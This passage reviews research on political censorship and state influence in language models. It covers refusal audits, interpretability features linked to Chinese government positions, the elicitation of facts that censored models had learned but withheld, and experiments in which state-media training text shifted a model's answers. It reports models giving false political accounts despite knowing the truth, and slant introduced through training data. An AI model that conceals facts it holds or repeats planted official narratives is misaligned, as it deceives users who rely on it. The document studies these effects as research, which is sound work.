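The evidence for the contrast is also thin. In a comparison by language, Phi refused none of the English questions and 19% of the Chinese ones, but the Chinese set contained only the two harshest levels, so its refusals could reflect the language as much as the provocation. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, answered all 32 English questions in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused some questions on the same subjects in Chinese.

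The follow-up provides evidence that at least one model refuses by topic. Across 15 political categories, Qwen3-8B refused all eight questions about Tiananmen and only one of the other 112.

### The 46-model screen

Frank examined how common political restriction is by asking 46 models sensitive questions and their parallels, then comparing how often each model restricted its answers to the two kinds. A first screen with eight questions of each kind suggested large gaps in 14 models, including some from outside China. Most of these gaps disappeared when Frank repeated the screen with 32 questions of each kind. Kimi K2's gap fell from 88 points to 9, and one DeepSeek model's from 75 points to −3.

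Of the 38 models that returned usable results, four restricted answers about China at least 20 points more often than answers about the parallels: Qwen3-8B and Baidu's Ernie (both 74 points), Amazon's Nova (38) and a model from the Chinese company Meituan (21). For another 29 models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the difference was within 10 points in either direction.

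One changed answer moves a rate by 12.5 points when there are eight questions, but by only about 3 points when there are 32. That explains some of the instability, but probably not all of it. Ernie's gap went from −50 to +74, which is too large a change for a few chance answers to explain. The small set may have contained unrepresentative questions, or the service Frank used to reach the models may have had faults.

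Nova is the only American model of the four. Frank suggests that patterns in its training data might be responsible, but did not test this.

### Refusals and reframing in the Qwen family

The model family in which Frank saw refusals fall to zero while reframing rose is Alibaba's Qwen. Frank asked four Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and an AI judge scored the answers that weren't refusals from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure government talking points):

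| Model | Release | Refusals | Average score for reframing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

Yang and colleagues found a similar shift in Qwen's image models. As with the image models, it isn't clear that reframing replaced refusal. Refusals rose from one question to four before falling to zero, and the score was already close to the maximum in 2024. The judge also marked two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as looking like refusals. Frank calls the pattern only suggestive because it covers one company's models.

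The scoring is a further weakness. In a separate set of 96 answers, the same AI judge labelled 43 as politically evasive, but a human reviewer agreed on only 14 of them and found most of the others incomplete or generic. If the judge made similar mistakes with the Qwen answers, the scores are too high. Still, every model scored about 1 on the parallel questions from outside China, so the judge didn't find slant everywhere.

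### A feature for Chinese government positions

Frank knew which concept to look for, but Jiralerspong and Bricken used a method that doesn't require choosing one in advance. It compares the internal activity of two models and sorts the recurring patterns, called features, into those both models share and those only one has.

Researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Changing the corresponding direction in Llama had almost no effect. Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty and Hong Kong's political status.

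A second comparison, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, found a similar feature in a small DeepSeek model. This is limited confirmation, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, which may already have had the feature. The small DeepSeek model in Frank's study also comes from the Qwen family.

Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Meta trained Llama on a great deal of American writing, which could explain the feature without any order from the US government. Qwen's feature could also have come from Chinese writing in its training data.

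Weakening the two features had different effects, though. Qwen refused the Tiananmen question without any intervention, and weakening its feature stopped the refusal. Llama's ordinary answer was already balanced, and weakening its feature had no interpretable effect. The Chinese feature also appeared in every run of the analysis, while the American one appeared in four of five.

The method still relies heavily on human judgment. Most of the features found in only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken searched the list for worrying features, and earlier research had led them to expect the political ones. An AI judge scored the effects of each of the two main features on 30 questions.

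### Knowledge that the models withhold

Pan and Xu couldn't tell whether the model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist had learned the correct information but didn't output it, or had never learned it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) presents strong evidence that two Qwen3 models have learned much more than their answers usually include.

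Researchers asked 90 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model gave 26% of the facts. After training that encouraged honesty in general, it gave 73%. The training material was unrelated to the sensitive subjects, so it couldn't have taught the model the missing facts.

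Both models could also identify their own false answers about as well as an American model could, at least when the researchers presented the answers as another model's work. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, also gave many more of the facts under some conditions.

The percentages don't show how often Qwen misleads people, because Casademunt and colleagues chose the questions that one of the models had answered worst. An OpenAI model generated the list of facts and a Google model checked it, so the list could contain errors or American assumptions. That matters little for a fact such as the use of candles to commemorate the Tiananmen dead, and a biased list wouldn't explain why the same model's score almost tripled.

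A model that gives a false account of Tiananmen, but an accurate one under other conditions, is better evidence of political control than a model that refuses to answer. Developers also train models to refuse some questions for safety reasons, including questions about nerve agents, even though the models may contain the answers. But they usually have no safety reason to train a model to replace a true account with a false one.

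### What internal evidence says about the cause

GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing requests that might infringe copyright. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. OpenAI's fear of lawsuits is a likely reason for the feature. A developer can train a separate mechanism in response to a law, a regulator's instruction or a commercial worry, and it might look the same in each case.

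Evidence from inside a model can narrow down when a restriction was introduced. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for subjects on which a model's internal activity differs from what its behaviour on ordinary requests would predict. Questions about sensitive Chinese politics stood out in Qwen2.5-7B, scoring about five standard deviations above ordinary harmless questions on one measure. They barely stood out in a DeepSeek model, and a similar comparison with Llama 2 did not show this effect.

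Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the difference arose in post-training. The signal was much weaker than for behaviours researchers had deliberately hidden in models, and they say it can't show whether Alibaba intended the difference. Post-training on general examples could have had the same effect by accident.

Alibaba could resolve more of this than outsiders can. If it saved copies of a model throughout training, researchers could find the stage when the model began refusing to answer the Tiananmen question and check whether Alibaba had labelled the training examples from that stage with risks from China's test standard.

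## State influence through training data

A government can affect chatbots it has no power to regulate, because models learn from text that it has written, ordered or censored. State media publish the official account online. They are publicly funded and usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers, and some are suing AI companies for using their articles. Censors also delete criticism, so models can't learn from it.

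*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that trace state influence from Chinese newspapers to commercial chatbots. Only one directly shows that state text can cause a slant, because it alone changes a model's training text and measures the effect.

### State text in the training data

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of text that the Chinese state had coordinated. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, some of them from commercial papers. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these texts. CulturaX is an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

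About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this text by excluding those sites.

State text was about 12 times as common as text from Chinese Wikipedia when the researchers searched for copies of both in the same way. Pages matching state articles outnumbered Wikipedia's own pages by 41 to 1, but that ratio exaggerates the difference because it includes copies of state articles anywhere on the web and leaves out copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites.

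OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five of the companies' models had memorised state text. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state text. The models closely reproduced the remaining ten words for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the models were trained on state text, but it doesn't show that the text changed their answers about politics.

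### Is China an autocracy?

To test the effect of such text, the researchers used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model whose training data had included very little Chinese. They trained copies of it on up to 64,000 more Chinese documents. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news about similar subjects from state-controlled media, and another on ordinary web pages without the known state text. All the copies then had the same post-training in English.

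GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a model that had received only the post-training. After just 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The answers to one question, after training on all 64,000 documents, illustrate the difference:

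| Added text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country with a "people's democracy" |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, China is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, China is an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |

The copies differed only in the added text, so this experiment shows that the text caused the effect. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. The state articles came near the end of Llama's training, and later text tends to affect a model more. They also came thousands in a row, whereas only about one in 60 Chinese pages in CulturaX matched state text.

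The added articles changed Llama's answers most in Chinese, less in Japanese and Korean, and somewhat in English. If commercial models have learned from similar articles, they should therefore describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

### The same questions in two languages

Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The researchers translated the answers so that the assistants couldn't tell which language each was originally in. The assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

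When AI judges compared answers to a similar set of questions, they found the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users about Xi or the Communist Party. These percentages don't measure how biased the answers were. Claude Opus could score 88.2% even if its Chinese answers were only slightly more favourable than its English ones.

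The comparison shows that the language used affects a model's answers, but it doesn't establish the reason. People writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China for reasons unrelated to the state, and developers may do less post-training in Chinese. But several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Patriotism among Chinese writers wouldn't easily explain the more favourable answers about North Korea, but friendly coverage in state media could.

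### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media have this effect, it should also appear in other countries with little press freedom. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Denmark. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, both in the national language and in English.

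The less press freedom a country had, the more often asking about it in its own language rather than English produced the answer more favourable to those in power. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern remained when the researchers compared each language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It didn't appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it probably doesn't come from some languages being more polite in general.

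This is still a correlation, and Turkmenistan and Denmark differ in many ways besides press freedom, including how much training text is available in their languages. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains all of them together. That seems reasonable, but the studies don't show how much of the gap between languages comes from state media.

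The influence also need not be deliberate. In the Good Authority essay *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers say they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence the models, though they expect governments to try in future. Such influence is not always harmful. A small additional study of vaccination schedules suggests that public-health communication can affect models too, and few people would object to a model learning the right schedule from a health ministry.

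### The updated audit

Developers have since replaced the models used in the original audits, so the team repeated the audits on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, all nine still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between its Chinese and English answers to questions about China, with the Chinese answer more favourable in 59% of comparisons. Its English answers were also strongly favourable, and one called China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy". Because a comparison between languages can miss a model that is slanted in all of them, the team also compared the models with each other within each language, using a method described in *Cross-Model Audit*. DeepSeek V4 Pro was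 the most favourable to China in both languages.

The update also leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. The results therefore describe only the slant of the remaining answers and can't show whether state media also affect refusals. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom persists in newer models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of those questions and GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5%.

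### One language in two scripts

Chinese and English differ in much more than censorship. Ahmed and Knockel (2024), in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, proposed a closer comparison, which gives a model the same Chinese sentence in Simplified and in Traditional characters. More of the model's training text in Simplified characters comes from mainland China. They also found that Common Crawl contains pages from 325 of 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules, though this doesn't show how much of the archive comes from those sites.

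Ahmed and colleagues then ran the full comparison on seven American models, asking each to "tell me about" more than 1,100 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, and 491 ordinary nouns as a control. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in Traditional characters described surveillance, concentration camps and genocide.

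The overall results are less clear than this example. The researchers trained a classifier to tell articles in Baidu's censored encyclopedia from those in Chinese Wikipedia. When they asked in Chinese, GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2 gave answers that resembled censored text significantly more often in Simplified characters than in Traditional. Llama 3.2 also showed a significant difference on the ordinary nouns, while the other three did not. The two Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with almost no Simplified answers resembling censored text but many Traditional ones.

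Refusals don't fit the theory well either. Five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters. Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, which seems too loose a standard.

Traditional Chinese may also be an imperfect baseline. In the Llama experiment, scripted news in Simplified characters made answers in Traditional characters more favourable too. Comparing answers in the two character sets could therefore understate the influence of state text.

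### Chinese models on other countries' politics

The Chinese government's phrasing also appears in answers to questions that aren't about China. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, tested four Chinese models on 40 topics in 36 countries, with Taiwan as a separate case. When CEIAS asked Kimi K2.5 how Australia views the international order, the answer soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party and China's "community with a shared future for mankind".

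Claude scored how far each answer had drifted to unnecessary material about China. In English, CEIAS flagged 551 of 5,760 answers, or about one in ten. The topic mattered more than the country. Questions about food and geography rarely caused trouble outside Taiwan, while questions about human rights or political opposition often did. The table shows how often material about China displaced much or all of the answer on the ten most sensitive topics:

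| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

CEIAS thinks China's rules for chatbots are the likely cause. Training text could also explain the increase in Mandarin, since Chinese state media often use these phrases when discussing human rights. But all four companies can collect text from the same Chinese web, and Qwen's rate barely changed between languages while GLM's rose by 54 points. Differences in post-training or system prompts probably explain much of this gap.

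The study can't separate these causes. CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary whose hosts may add their own instructions, and asked each question only once in each language. It also didn't test American or European models, which could have shown how much of the language effect occurs without Chinese regulation.

### Does language or origin matter more?

Pan and Xu found that the language of a question explained less than whether the model came from China. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found nearly the reverse. They asked two American and two Chinese models for help with writing about 60 political issues, such as China's control over Tibet and American policy on Taiwan. They then classified each text by how positive or negative it was. The table shows the share of texts that were entirely positive about the issue:

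| Model | Issues about China, in English | Issues about China, in Chinese | Issues about the US, in English | Issues about the US, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

On issues about China, GPT-4o-mini wrote entirely positive texts about twice as often in Chinese as DeepSeek did in English. Some of this difference is a general effect of writing in Chinese, because all four models were also more positive about American issues in Chinese than in English. But those increases were only 5 to 8 points, compared with 10 to 23 points for issues about China.

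Lim and Röttger measured how much the mix of positive, neutral and negative texts changed when they switched the language or switched between American and Chinese models. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average change was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for the model's country of origin. Language had the larger effect on many issues about China, while country of origin had the larger effect on most issues about the United States.

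The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things. Pan and Xu mainly counted refusals, short answers and errors, while Lim and Röttger measured opinions and saw refusals in at most 5.3% of texts. Companies can create refusals through post-training and filters, which would explain why refusals depend on who made the model. Opinions could depend more on the training data in each language. This is only a hypothesis, since the studies also used different models and some of Lim and Röttger's issues were mild, such as the role of giant pandas in diplomacy.

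### A slant that nobody ordered

These findings make it harder to attribute a chatbot's evasive answers to either safety tuning or state censorship. Suppose ChatGPT gives a vague account of the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese and a detailed one in English. Even if OpenAI did not train it to avoid the subject and no Chinese official asked for a vague answer, Chinese censorship of newspapers and websites could have helped produce that answer by shaping the training data.

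This possibility matters more for reframing than for refusals. A model trained mostly on official accounts will tend to repeat them. News articles rarely show an assistant declining to help, so they are unlikely to be a direct source of refusals. Researchers could check this by repeating the Llama experiment and counting refusals as well as favourable answers.

The Chinese state can also influence training text directly, because its test standard requires providers to screen that text for political risks. If a DeepSeek model has little information about a dissident, censors may have deleted pages about that person before the company collected its training text, or the company may have removed them to comply with the standard. The model's answers alone wouldn't show which of these happened.

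### Removing text for safety

Developers also remove training text to make models safer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the model's weights. Moonshot says this made the model less capable of hacking.

Removing text from the training data makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing questions more easily than they can add knowledge it never acquired.

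A company could use the same method to remove pages about the 1989 killings, but that would protect a government from criticism, while removing attack instructions protects potential victims of hacking. Moonshot also announced the reduction in hacking ability when it introduced the model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). China's standard doesn't require companies to publish what they screen out.

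Disclosing what was removed from training data gives outsiders something to check, but it doesn't by itself make the removal legitimate. A company could openly delete political history or quietly delete instructions for making a nerve agent. For political text, a developer could give outsiders something to check by training two small models, one with pages that match state media and one without, and publishing how their answers about China differ.
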